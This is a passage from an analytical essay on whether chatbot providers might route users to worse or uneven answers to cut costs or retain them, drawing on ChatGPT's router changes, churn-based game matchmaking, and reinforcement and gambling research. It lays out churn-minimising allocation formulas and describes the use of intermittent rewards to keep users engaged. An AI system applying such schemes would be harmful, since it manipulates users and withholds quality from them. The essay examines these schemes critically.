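Plus subscribers were already paying for the reasoning models, but 93% of them didn't use one on a typical day. With the router, more of them used one without having to learn anything about the models. The free plan had hundreds of millions of users, so even its smaller-looking rise meant millions more people getting slow, expensive answers.

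Many users hated the change at first. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described the reaction less than a week after the launch but suggested that routing might still be the future of AI. The reaction was partly due to a fault in the router, which Altman said had stopped working for part of the first day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Users evidently noticed when routing failed for everyone at once, but a change that affected only a few of them would have been much harder to spot.

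OpenAI soon gave users some control back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes three settings, including Auto, which left the choice to the router. It also reports the return of GPT-4o, an older model that some users missed. Altman expected most people to stay on Auto.

### Why OpenAI removed it for free users

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users on the Free and Go plans. They would now get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "To maximize choice". The company also told Wired that, according to user feedback, Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring automatic switching back for them when the technology improved.

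Wired's unnamed source gave a different reason, saying the router had reduced the number of daily active users because a reasoning model can take minutes to answer a complex question and many people don't want to wait.

The two accounts are similar, because if people prefer quick answers, some will say so and others will just stop opening the app. But "choice" describes the change poorly, since free users could already choose the reasoning model themselves and only lost the option of having the router choose it for them. Before the router, fewer than one in a hundred free users used a reasoning model each day. If use fell back to that level, about six in a hundred lost a more careful answer that they would have got without asking, although some of them would not have needed it.

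Cost is the other obvious explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* takes that view and suggests that OpenAI was betting people wouldn't notice. Cost would explain why paying Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, but so would patience, since people who pay for ChatGPT probably bring it harder questions and may be more willing to wait for the answers. Removing the router both saved money and made ChatGPT faster, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more to OpenAI.

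OpenAI has not published the size of the fall in daily users or how it measured it, which makes the claim much weaker. Comparing the months before and after August 2025 would be misleading, because the company also changed the models. An A/B test of the router would avoid that problem.

Even a well-measured fall in daily users would not show that people were better off with the fast model. Someone who believes a quick wrong answer may be as likely to return tomorrow as someone who waited for the right one. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic version of ChatGPT after trusting users' reactions too much. The router had a related weakness because OpenAI trained it partly on when users switched models. A user might switch to the fast model because the careful answer was no better or because they were too impatient to wait for it, and the switch looks the same in both cases.

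The Decoder also raises the concern that the rollback removed a safety feature. The router had been sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. But OpenAI had already stopped relying on those models for this by December. In October it updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, which it said now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model, and began sending them there because it answered faster. The December change therefore probably made less difference to users in distress than it first appears.

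### How ChatGPT chooses now

Since the rollback, OpenAI has moved most of the decision from the router to the user. Its release notes record these changes:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 17 September 2025 | Paying users can set the thinking time. The new default is shorter than the old one for Plus subscribers. |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching ends for Free and Go. |
| 10 January 2026 | OpenAI shortens the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2, and shortens Extended by mistake. |
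| 3–4 February 2026 | OpenAI shortens Standard again slightly and restores Extended. |
| 17 March 2026 | For paying users, automatic switching moves to a setting that they can turn on or off. |
| 10 June 2026 | A simpler menu offers levels from Instant to Extra High, with automatic switching from Instant to Medium still optional. |
| 6 August 2026 | Plus and Pro users get a slider for thinking time. Free and Go users are promised unlimited text chats and a Think button. |
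| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking. |

By the end of October 2026, even the optional switching had gone for most individual subscribers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that Plus and Pro users on the web choose a thinking level themselves, and that a setting for automatic extra thinking remains in ChatGPT Business. Free and Go users get a cheaper model called Luna and can press Think when they want it to take longer. (OpenAI's pages disagree about whether this is the GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 version of Luna.)

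Some automatic choices remain. On the $200 Pro plan, someone who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro is moved to GPT-5.6 at Medium. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", which respond to common factual questions without using saved memories or past chats. These changes depend on the user's plan, past use or question, and none requires a forecast of whether the user will stay.

Users can now pay for speed as well, and they at least know what the extra money is for. Since September 2026, the $500-a-month Pro plan has included a faster version of GPT-6 Astra for longer work and coding tasks. Users on cheaper Pro plans can't get this version even by buying extra credits.

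Because of a mistake in January 2026, people who had deliberately chosen Extended thinking got less of it than before for 25 days, under the same name. OpenAI admitted the mistake and corrected it, and there is no reason to think it was aimed at anyone. But it shows that the earlier worry about names no longer describing what users get is a practical one. OpenAI also said that it periodically adjusts default thinking times based on "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. So the company continues to measure how people respond to more or less thinking, and it has not published the results.

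### Worse results and slower answers

Google could apparently make its search results much worse without losing much, while OpenAI reportedly lost daily users when its router gave more careful answers. The two cases are not directly comparable, because Google's study was about worse results alone, whereas the router improved answers and also made people wait for them. The fall in use, if it happened, therefore does not show that ChatGPT's users were indifferent to accuracy.

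The routing model's net value of an attempt, V × p − t, makes the difference clearer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user (V). The fast model is right 70% of the time (p) and has a waiting penalty of 0.05 (t), so its net value is 0.65. The reasoning model is right 85% of the time but has a waiting penalty of 0.3, so its net value is 0.55. Users in this made-up example should prefer the fast model, even though they care about accuracy. If the reasoning model's waiting penalty fell to 0.15, its net value would rise to 0.70 and they should prefer it.

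GPT-6 may bring real users closer to that point, because they can start reading before the model has finished thinking. Fast models are also getting better. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, Luna, the free model, gave about 62% fewer responses with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did. Sol, the paid model, gave 68% fewer. If the older model had made errors in 20 responses out of 100, Luna would have made them in about 8 and Sol in about 6. On this test, free users gained far more from the new release than they would have from moving to the paid model.

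Google and OpenAI were also in very different markets. Google was its users' familiar default and, in the court's view, had no serious competition. ChatGPT's users could get a faster answer from a rival chatbot, often for free, and the subscription data described earlier suggests that people switch readily. An AI provider would therefore be rash to assume it could copy Google's result. It might come closer with users who have years of saved conversations and connected files in one chatbot, because they have more to lose by leaving.

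A finding like Google's could tempt a provider to save money by giving people something worse, which most of them would presumably reject if asked. In OpenAI's case, many users may prefer the cheaper answer, at least at the moment they ask. A fast default is therefore hard to object to, provided that people who need a careful answer can find the button. The provider's motives are also hard to judge, since it can describe a saving as a response to what users want and be partly right.

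Google's public figures cover search users as a whole. In December 2025, OpenAI used subscription plans to decide who kept the router, so free users lost it on the same day whether or not they were about to leave.

OpenAI does make predictions about individual users for another purpose, which is to protect minors. In January 2026 it began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, using the age they give, how long the account has existed, the times of day they are active and how their use changes over time. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get extra safeguards. Users can check whether the safeguards apply to them, and an adult whom the system has misjudged can prove their age with a selfie. The prediction changes what ChatGPT will discuss, but OpenAI has not said that it affects the model or the thinking time. Account age and changes in how often someone visits are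 also among the most useful predictors of who will leave.

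## Video games that choose opponents to keep people playing

Competitive online games use software to decide who plays whom, which the industry calls matchmaking. Most of this software pairs people of similar skill, on the theory that close games are more fun. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing the pairs so that as few people as possible stop playing. Several of the researchers worked at Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the FIFA and Madden sports games. The paper describes every step from a prediction about a person to what that person gets, which no AI company has done.

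### Pairing players by churn risk

The method starts with a skill model, which uses past results to estimate how likely each waiting player is to beat each of the others. A churn model then predicts how likely a player is to stop playing, given their recent record and the result of the next match. Finally, an algorithm searches for the set of pairs with the lowest total churn risk:

best pairing = the pairing with the smallest sum, over all its pairs (i, j), of c(i, j) + c(j, i)

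Here c(i, j) is the probability that player i churns after a match against player j. It can differ from c(j, i) because the same match can please one player and discourage the other.

A churn model that took in everything about both players would need a huge amount of data. Chen and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that an opponent affects someone's decision to leave only through the result:

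c(i, j) + c(j, i) ≈ sum over results r of P(r, given both players' skill) × [c(i, after r) + c(j, after r)]

The result r can be a win, a loss or a draw for player i. The skill model supplies P, and the churn model supplies the two terms in the brackets.

The researchers had data on 36.9 million one-on-one matches between 1.68 million players of a popular, unnamed EA game. They give the share of players who stopped playing for seven days after different sequences of match results. Some of those figures are below, with the most recent result last in each sequence.

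| Last three results | Stopped playing for 7 days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Draw, draw, draw | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

The latest result matters most, since every run of results in the table that ends in a loss has a higher churn risk than every run that doesn't. More surprisingly, players who have won three times in a row leave more often than those who have just won after two losses, perhaps because easy wins get boring.

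Suppose a player who has lost twice meets one who has won twice. If the first player wins, their churn risk is about 2.7% and the second player's is 4.9%, for a total of 7.6%. If the second player wins, the risks are 5.1% and 3.7%, for a total of 8.8%. The company loses fewer people on average if the first player wins, because winning lowers the first player's risk by 2.4 percentage points but the second player's by only 1.2.

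The company can choose who plays whom, but it can't decide who wins. For example, four people might be waiting for a match. Two are strong players who have each lost twice, and two are weaker players who have each won twice. A strong player beats a weaker one 80% of the time, and there are no draws.

| Pairing | Expected leavers per 100 such groups |
|---|---|
| Strong against strong, weak against weak | 16.4 |
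| Each strong player against a weak one | 15.7 |

The lopsided pairing keeps fewer than one player in 400 from leaving. To do this, the company cuts each weaker player's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. It chooses these players because their recent wins make them less likely to leave over a loss. They are in much the same position as the loyal subscriber in the tax-form example.

The method compares what happens after a win with what happens after a loss, so it is closer to uplift modelling than to ranking people by churn risk. But the figures come from ordinary play, where people who lose three times in a row may be newer or less keen, and some of them would have left after a win too. The company would have to vary the pairings at random to find out how many.

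### When a fair match is the best match

Pairing people by skill can also minimise churn. Chen and colleagues show that this happens if churn depends only on the next result and a draw loses fewer players in total than a match with a winner and a loser, because evenly matched players should draw more often. If a draw loses more players, skill matching is the worst possible policy for reducing churn.

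Neither case closely fits the game they studied. About 20% of its matches ended in draws whatever the difference in skill, so closer matching would hardly change the number of draws. Every other match has one winner and one loser. If a win reduced every player's churn risk by the same amount, it wouldn't matter who won, so any gain has to come from giving wins to the players whose decision to stay depends on them most.

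### A small gain in a simulation

The researchers tested the method in a simulation. They filled a waiting pool with players whose skill and recent records came from the real data, paired them in different ways, and used their models to simulate who won and who left. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size. The table gives the average number of players who stayed.

| Players waiting | Skill matching | Engagement matching | Change |
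|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.52 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.96 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.05 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.43 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.24 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

Chen and colleagues report an average gain over skill matching of 0.7% per round. That average leaves out the pool of 100 players, where their method did worse than skill matching. Including that pool lowers the average to about 0.3%. They also report gains of 1.1% for 400 players and 0.6% for 500, but these appear to be gains over random pairing rather than skill matching.

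The result for 100 players is odd. The researchers used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to determine who leaves, so on average no other pairing should beat their method. They suggest that randomness matters more in a small pool, but a gap of 0.6 players is far too big to be chance after 10,000 rounds. The runs probably differed in some way the researchers don't report. If so, the gains in the larger pools are less reliable than they look, because they are no bigger than this unexplained loss.

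The simulation also uses a loose definition of leaving. A player counts as having churned if they don't play again within eight hours, even if they have only gone to work or to bed. By this definition, nearly half the players churned after each match.

The paper's most impressive number, a 15% gain in players retained over 20 matches, is just the average gain of 0.7% per match compounded (1.007^20 ≈ 1.15). The researchers didn't simulate 20 matches in a row. If only 52% of players stayed after each match, as in the simulation, about two in a million would be left after 20. Real players vary, and the keen ones would last much longer, but a 15% increase in such a small group would still add few players.

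### Does the gain keep growing?

A later study in the journal *Management Science* looks at the effects of matchmaking over many rounds. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, start with a model in which players are either strong or weak, and people quit after a losing streak. (This is Mingliu Chen. The EA paper's lead author is Zhengxing Chen.)

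Suppose players quit after two losses in a row and every match is even. Someone who has just won will play six more matches on average, and someone who has just lost will play four. If the player who has just lost wins the next match, they can expect to play six more after it, but if they lose, they quit. Winning rather than losing that match therefore adds six matches on average. For the player who has just won, it adds only two, because they can expect six more matches after a win and four after a loss.

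In the simplest version of the model, strong players always beat weak ones. The company can keep everyone for another round by matching a strong player who has just lost with a weak player who has just won. But the weak player loses that match and is then one loss away from quitting, so the company needs to find someone who will lose to them. To choose good matches, the company therefore has to plan several matches ahead.

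For this reason the benefit can't compound for ever. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei prove in their *Online Appendix* that the total amount of play is finite under any matchmaking policy if no new players arrive. They point out that this contradicts the idea, which they attribute to the EA paper, that the advantage should grow exponentially.

They then fitted a more realistic version of the model to data from Lichess, an online chess site. The dataset covered 5.4 million matches, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026). The best policy produced 4% to 6% more engagement than skill matching. Again, this was a calculation from past behaviour, and nobody on Lichess was given a different opponent. In the appendix's main comparison, random pairing did about 2% to 6% worse than skill matching, so skill matching seems to be a good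 starting point in chess even if it isn't quite the best policy.

### From papers to live games

There is no evidence that EA ever used its researchers' method. Many players have long suspected it of a similar practice, secretly making a game harder or easier during play. EA does own a patent on adjusting difficulty according to how long someone will probably keep playing. According to the abstract in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 10,357,718*, the adjustments "may not be detectable" by users.

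EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* denies that the technology was ever in FIFA, Madden or NHL. Players who had sued EA over it dropped the case after the company gave them technical information and access to its engineers. The denial concerns the difficulty of the games themselves and doesn't mention how EA chooses opponents. EA has been fairly open about how it chooses them in its shooter *Apex Legends*. EA's *Apex Legends* (2026) describes five matchmaking tests, most of them meant to make matches fairer or waiting times more reasonable. None of the five tests uses a forecast of who will leave.

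In 2024, the Chinese company NetEase extended EA's idea to games between teams, with a system that Wang, Liu and colleagues describe in *EnMatch*. The system predicts each player's engagement, including whether they will leave, and chooses teams to maximise the total. They report trying it in two live games as well as in simulations.

Their data show that whether people leave depends on their role in the game as well as the result. In a popular three-a-side game, 8.4% of people left after losing three times in a row in a leading role, compared with 6.2% in a supporting role. After three wins, supporting players were more likely to leave, at 5.9% compared with 4.9% of leading players. A company that chose opponents using only wins and losses would miss this and arrange some wins for the wrong people.

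### Activision's unannounced experiment

The best-known live test of matchmaking changed how much skill counted and did not use predictions of which players would quit. In early 2024 Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* shooting games, gave skill less weight when choosing opponents for half the North American players of *Modern Warfare III*. The other half got the usual matchmaking. Activision did not tell players about the test, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024).

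Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) divides players into ten equal groups by skill and compares each group with similar players who had the usual matchmaking. After a month, players in nine of the ten groups were less likely to return within 14 days. Only the most skilled group was more likely to return, presumably because its players had more weak opponents to beat. Players in eight groups also became more likely to quit mid-match.

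Some news reports mistook these shares of players for the size of the effect. TweakTown's *Activision ran a secret experiment with 50% of Call of Duty's players* describes the return rate as "down by a staggering 90%", and McEvoy writes in *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* that the quit rate rose by 80%. Activision concedes that the effect on return rates "may appear small", but argues that it would add up over time, because if weaker players leave, average players become the weakest and start to leave too, until only experts remain. This is plausible, but the test lasted only one month, which is too short to show it.

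Activision also tried the opposite, matching players more strictly by skill. Quit rates fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse time. The company decided against the change for the sake of "balance", though a company that cared only about the number of satisfied players would probably have made it.

Activision has since moved the other way. In July 2026 it further reduced the role of skill in matchmaking in a newer game, *Black Ops 7*, according to *Call of Duty is further reducing skill-based matchmaking* (Mahmoud, 2026). The new system is inspired by older *Call of Duty* games, according to GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better*. The 2024 results evidently didn't settle the matter, even for the company that produced them. Many keen players dislike skill matching because it makes every match hard work, and a company may care about their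 opinion more than their share of the player base would suggest.

### Easier puzzles for people who might leave

One mobile game company did almost exactly what the tax-form example describes, except that it made nobody's service worse. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses an experiment by the maker of a free puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. The company treated anyone who had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week as at risk of leaving. It secretly made the puzzles easier for a random selection of these players by putting more pieces of the same colour next to each other. The less someone had played, the more help they got, and the software recalculated the amount of help every night.

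The experiment covered about 330,000 players. These are the results from each player's first day in it:

| | Normal puzzles | Easier puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Returned within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Over the following month, the players with easier puzzles played about ten more rounds each, and the researchers estimated that engagement rose by roughly 20% overall. This is much stronger evidence than EA's simulation, because the company assigned real people at random and observed what they did.

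The players also spent more money, which the company hadn't expected, because easier puzzles reduce the need for the extras it sold to help with hard ones. Players did buy fewer extras per round, but they played more rounds and were more willing to pay to skip the five-day waits that the game imposes every 20 levels. Ascarza and colleagues think this was because the players had been making progress and wanted to continue.

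Unlike some of the retention offers described earlier, the easier puzzles don't seem to have backfired. The players saw no offer and just had better luck with the puzzles.

The rule is a crude guide to who needs help. Someone who plays 50 rounds a week and has been stuck on the same level for days gets no help, while someone who was on holiday gets easier puzzles. The experiment also doesn't show whether the company chose the right people, because it never offered easier puzzles to its most active players. Anyone who worked out the rule could get easier puzzles by taking a few days off.

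### From opponents to answers

An AI provider could take over most of EA's design. In place of the skill model, it would need a prediction of how likely each of its models is to answer a request well. The churn model would work much as before:

churn risk with model m = P(good answer from m) × c(after a good answer) + P(bad answer from m) × c(after a bad answer)

The provider would then choose a model for each user to keep total churn as low as its computing budget allowed. Suppose the reasoning model raises the chance of a good answer from 60% to 85% for two users, one frustrated and one contented. Suppose also, using the game's figures only as an illustration, that a good answer lowers churn risk by 2.4 percentage points for the frustrated user and 1.2 for the contented one. The reasoning model would then lower the frustrated user's risk by 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 points and the contented user's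 by 0.3. If the budget covered the reasoning model for only one of them, the frustrated user would get it.

A chatbot provider with enough computing capacity can give two users good answers, whereas EA can't let both players win the same match. Users compete only for that capacity, and the provider can buy more. A provider that gives its loyal users worse answers is therefore making a choice about cost, and it can't argue, as a game company can, that somebody has to lose.

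Games can get around this by adding bots, which are opponents controlled by the computer, so that a player can win without another person losing. EA has been testing bots in *Apex Legends*, where they help to make fair matches when few people are online, but it found that they spoil the game for better players because the bots can't keep up.

The easier puzzles didn't take anything from other players either, and they cost the company almost nothing, so it could give them to everyone at risk of leaving. But an AI provider charging a flat fee would have to check that each upgrade brought in at least as much as it cost.

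Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Players know that they will lose about half of their fair matches, and the risk of losing is part of the appeal. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form hasn't agreed to receive some bad answers. There is also no reason to assume that they would tire of good answers as players seem to tire of winning, although people's attraction to unpredictable rewards complicates this. A game also records who won, while an AI provider often has to guess whether an answer was good.

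An AI provider would find these experiments easier to run than Activision did, though. Friends in *Call of Duty* play together, so people from the two halves of Activision's test sometimes ended up in the same match, which made the results harder to interpret. Chatbot users mostly work alone, so a provider could give half of them less reasoning time for a month and measure much more cleanly who stayed.

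## Slot machines and the pull of occasional success

A provider that gave some users mostly mediocre answers and a few excellent ones would rely on an old idea from psychology that people keep trying for longer when rewards come only occasionally. Experiments with animals and simulated slot machines support this idea well. The evidence is much weaker for people who have an attractive alternative, as most chatbot users do.

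### Pigeons that never knew when food was coming

Psychologists call the rule that links actions to rewards a schedule of reinforcement. In *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) recorded how pigeons pecked for grain under many such rules. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of pecks. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changes unpredictably around an average.

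In one experiment the average was 360 pecks per reward, but a single reward could take anywhere from 1 to 720. When Ferster and Skinner changed the rule to exactly 360 pecks every time, the birds began to take long breaks after eating. In the last 70 minutes of one session, a bird pecked only 250 times and never earned its next reward. The longer breaks disappeared after the unpredictable schedule resumed. Both schedules required the same average number of pecks per reward, but on the unpredictable schedule the first peck after eating might earn another reward.

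Ferster and Skinner also tested whether birds on a variable ratio peck fast only because they get food more often. They connected two boxes so that each time the first bird earned food, a reward also became available to the second. By the fourth session, the first bird was pecking two to three times a second. The second bird, which got food just as often but could not make it come sooner by pecking faster, pecked less than once a second. A chatbot's "regenerate" button is more like the first bird's box, because trying again faster brings a good answer sooner.

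In another pair, the first bird slowed down after the switch to a variable ratio and then gave up. Its next reward required 1,980 pecks, and it did not complete them in the four hours that remained. According to Ferster and Skinner, birds stop if the average number of pecks per reward gets too high, so an experimenter has to raise it carefully.

Slot machines differ slightly from the variable-ratio schedules used in laboratories. On a laboratory schedule, a reward becomes more likely with each unrewarded response, because there is a maximum number of responses that a reward can require. On a slot machine, the chance of winning is the same on every play. Knapp (1997) explains in *Behaviorism and Public Policy* that psychologists call the slot machine's schedule a random ratio, and that Skinner knew the difference but usually ignored it.

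### Carrying on after the rewards stop

Animals and people often persist longer without rewards if they are used to getting them only some of the time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect ("extinction" is the fading of a behaviour that is no longer rewarded). One explanation, described in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, is that it takes more attempts to discover that an unreliable reward has stopped. Someone whose chatbot has always worked will notice the first failure, but if it works only a quarter of the time, there is a 10% chance of eight failures in a row even when nothing has changed.

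Ferster and Skinner's records fit this explanation quite well. After the food stopped, a bird used to an average of 173 pecks per reward made about 5,000 more pecks at its old speed, which would previously have brought about 29 rewards. In a test after an average of 110 pecks per reward, the figure was about 3,000 pecks, or 27 rewards. In both cases, the pecking then slowed abruptly. Ferster and Skinner call this fairly rapid extinction, because birds used to getting food at unpredictable times, however many pecks they made, tapered off much more gradually.

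*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) found the effect in people. The researchers gave 122 participants a simulated slot machine that paid out on either 30% or 70% of plays. A loss cost 3p and a win brought 20p on average. Once a participant had won £10, the machine stopped paying out without warning, and the researchers counted how many of the next 50 chances to gamble the participant took.

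The table gives the numbers that their regression implies for a person of average impulsivity and depression.

| | Used to winning 30% of the time | Used to winning 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds between plays | 26 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| 3 seconds between plays | 19 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The gap is large, but the low win rate may not be the only cause. At these odds, a participant needed about 250 plays to reach £10 on the 30% machine and only about 75 on the other, so the more persistent group also had much more practice. The researchers also excluded three people from the group with the low win rate and long pauses because they had stopped almost as soon as they reached £10.

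While the machines were still paying, people played the generous one on about 90% of their chances, compared with 80% for the other machine, as estimated from the regression. A company that cares about total use has to count use both before and after the payouts stop, and it is unlikely to plan for its chatbot to stop working altogether.

### Equal rewards, delivered unevenly

The 70% machine also paid more per play, but an AI provider would want to know whether uneven quality is better at keeping users than steady quality with the same average. Hochman and Erev (2013) came closest to testing this in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*. They had 24 students choose repeatedly between two buttons that paid money. One button, the "promoted" option, paid either reliably or only some of the time, and the researchers made the occasional payments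 larger so that the totals were equal.

Students who had received the extra payments unevenly chose the promoted button more after the payments stopped. But while the payments continued, the unevenness made them choose it less. This second effect was much bigger, so uneven payments reduced use overall.

Another experiment varied how good the other button was. Uneven rewards reduced overall use of the promoted button when the alternative was attractive and increased it when the alternative was poor. Hochman and Erev explain both results by assuming that people pick whatever worked best in similar past situations, judging similarity by the last four outcomes. After each choice, the students saw what the other button would have paid. Chatbot users rarely see the answer a rival would have given, so they may be slower to leave.

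Field studies of work also cast doubt on the idea that occasional rewards make people work harder. Hochman and Erev cite one in which tree planters were less productive when they were rewarded only some of the time. In some research, productivity was lower even when the occasional rewards were worth more on average.

People are also harder to study in these experiments than pigeons. Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, had five adults press buttons for points. Most persisted longer after occasional rewards, but they tended to keep pressing after reliable ones too, and they pressed buttons that had never given points. The researchers suggest that participants may follow rules of their own or feel that the experimenter expects them to continue. The same could be true of chatbot users. Someone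 who has read that you should always regenerate an answer three times may do so whatever the chances of success.

### Do near-misses keep people playing?

A traditional slot machine has three spinning reels and pays when the symbols match. A near-miss, such as two cherries and a lemon, looks close to a win but does not help predict the next play. Many modern machines show jackpot symbols next to the winning line more often than would happen by chance. Skinner thought near-misses encouraged people to keep playing, and *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* quotes him as saying that this "costs the owner of the device nothing".

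The evidence that near-misses keep people playing is surprisingly poor. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviews the experiments, including a famous one by Kassinove and Schare. In that experiment, people saw near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays and could then continue on a machine that no longer paid out. They made an average of 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 further plays, respectively. The 30% group persisted longest, but the number of plays varied enormously within each group, and later attempts to reproduce the result mostly failed. In another well-known experiment, three-quarters of near-misses came just before a win, so people had good reason to play again after one.

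Pisklak and colleagues trained eight pigeons on a simple slot machine, then replaced the wins with either near-misses or losses that looked less like a win. The pigeons averaged 613 pecks with near-misses and 784 with the other losses. In a version with different lights, they averaged 678 with near-misses and 573 with the other losses. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant effect in a test on 178 students.

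The students' test also shows how weak the pull of random rewards can be. Each play cost 5 cents and had a one-in-five chance of paying 40 cents, so players gained 3 cents per play on average. Yet 118 of the 296 students who started, or 40%, quit before the machine stopped paying. They were free to leave with their winnings, and many apparently preferred to do something else.

A near-miss from a chatbot is more useful than one on a slot machine. Pisklak and colleagues draw a similar contrast with basketball, where a shot that nearly goes in helps the player improve. A program with one remaining bug may need only one more request, so it may be sensible for the user to continue.

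### Loot boxes and problem gambling

A loot box is a package of random items that video game players can buy with real money. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, asking about their spending and about problem gambling, or gambling that harms a person's life. The more people spent on loot boxes, the more severe their gambling problems tended to be.

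The researchers measured the link with eta squared, the share of the variation in one measure that goes with differences in another. It was about 5% (0.054) for loot boxes and 0.4% (0.004) for other purchases in games. The difference suggests that the random contents of loot boxes matter, since a general tendency to overspend should show up in both.

People who answer a survey about loot boxes may have unusually strong feelings about them. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know the study was about loot boxes. The link with problem gambling was almost the same size as before, at 0.051. *Adolescents and loot boxes* reports a larger link, 0.120, among older adolescents.

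These surveys don't establish the cause. Loot boxes might lead people into problem gambling, or they might attract people who already have a problem. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* also considers whether problem gamblers spend too much on everything in a game. It compares players' spending before and after *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterwards, which is evidence against the general overspending explanation. However, the result lost statistical significance in some analyses after a correction for the number of tests, and the comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes to the game.

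Even if loot boxes only attract existing problem gamblers, a company that sells them earns more from those people, which is a good reason to worry about loot boxes. The surveys are much weaker evidence about chatbots, because they concern people who repeatedly paid for a random prize.

### Who is most susceptible

*Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* describes research showing that frequent gamblers keep playing longer than others after they stop winning. Years of gambling may have caused this persistence, but people who were already persistent may also be more likely to become frequent gamblers.

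Personality seems to be a weak guide to how long people keep playing after the wins stop. In the simulated slot machine experiment, James and colleagues gave participants a 30-item questionnaire on impulsivity. Among people on the 30% machine with long pauses, those who scored ten points higher made about 14% more plays after the wins stopped. In a simpler analysis, impulsivity had no significant effect. Depression was associated with longer play only among people on the 70% machine with short pauses. The payout rate mattered far more. With long pauses, people on the 30% machine kept playing about four times as long as people on the 70% machine.

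If that pattern holds for chatbots, a provider would gain little from a personality profile. It might learn more from behaviour, such as how many times a user retries after a failure. But a user may keep retrying because they enjoy trying for a good answer or because they have a deadline. An A/B test of answer quality could distinguish these motives.

Gambling researchers have proposed using behavioural data to protect people. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) describes how software that learns from a person's behaviour could identify moments of high risk and respond to them. The survey warns that such systems need human oversight to avoid reinforcing the wrong behaviour. A company could also use the same predictions to exploit those high-risk moments. No AI provider has published a measure of how well it can predict which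 users respond to uneven answers.

### Retrying a chatbot

A chatbot with the same chance of success on each attempt already rewards users on a random-ratio schedule. If the chance is p, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get a success, and the probability of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of success on each try | Average number of tries | Users with no success after 8 tries |
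|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | about 3 in a million |
| 50% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 4 | 10% |
| 12.5% | 8 | 34% |

A provider therefore does not need to add randomness. If it moves a user from a model that succeeds half the time to one that succeeds a quarter of the time, the user needs twice as many tries on average, and the wait for a good answer becomes less predictable.

Like the routing model, this calculation treats every try as independent. Suppose instead that a model can solve 25% of a user's problems every time and can never solve the rest. It still succeeds on 25% of first attempts, but retrying is useless. A user who has learned from other tasks that retrying helps could waste a lot of time before realising this.

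A gambler who wins on a slot machine can play again for more money, but someone who gets a good answer about a tax form usually has no reason to ask again. Uneven quality could still bring people back with their next task, though a reliable chatbot would presumably do that better.

Hochman and Erev's results suggest that the users most at risk are those with poor alternatives, such as an employee whose company allows only one chatbot. Other users can easily switch to a rival. Failure can also drive people away before the next success, as a run of losses did with EA's players. The pigeons also had much less to distract them than chatbot users do. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* mentions a theory that pigeons keep working at a steady rate in the laboratory because there is little else to do in the box.

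### Is AI coding like gambling?

Programmers have made the comparison with gambling more than most people have. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) applies it to "vibe coding", in which people have an AI write large amounts of code that they may never read. Thomas quotes the developer Armin Ronacher, who spent two months prompting Claude excessively and built many tools that went unused.

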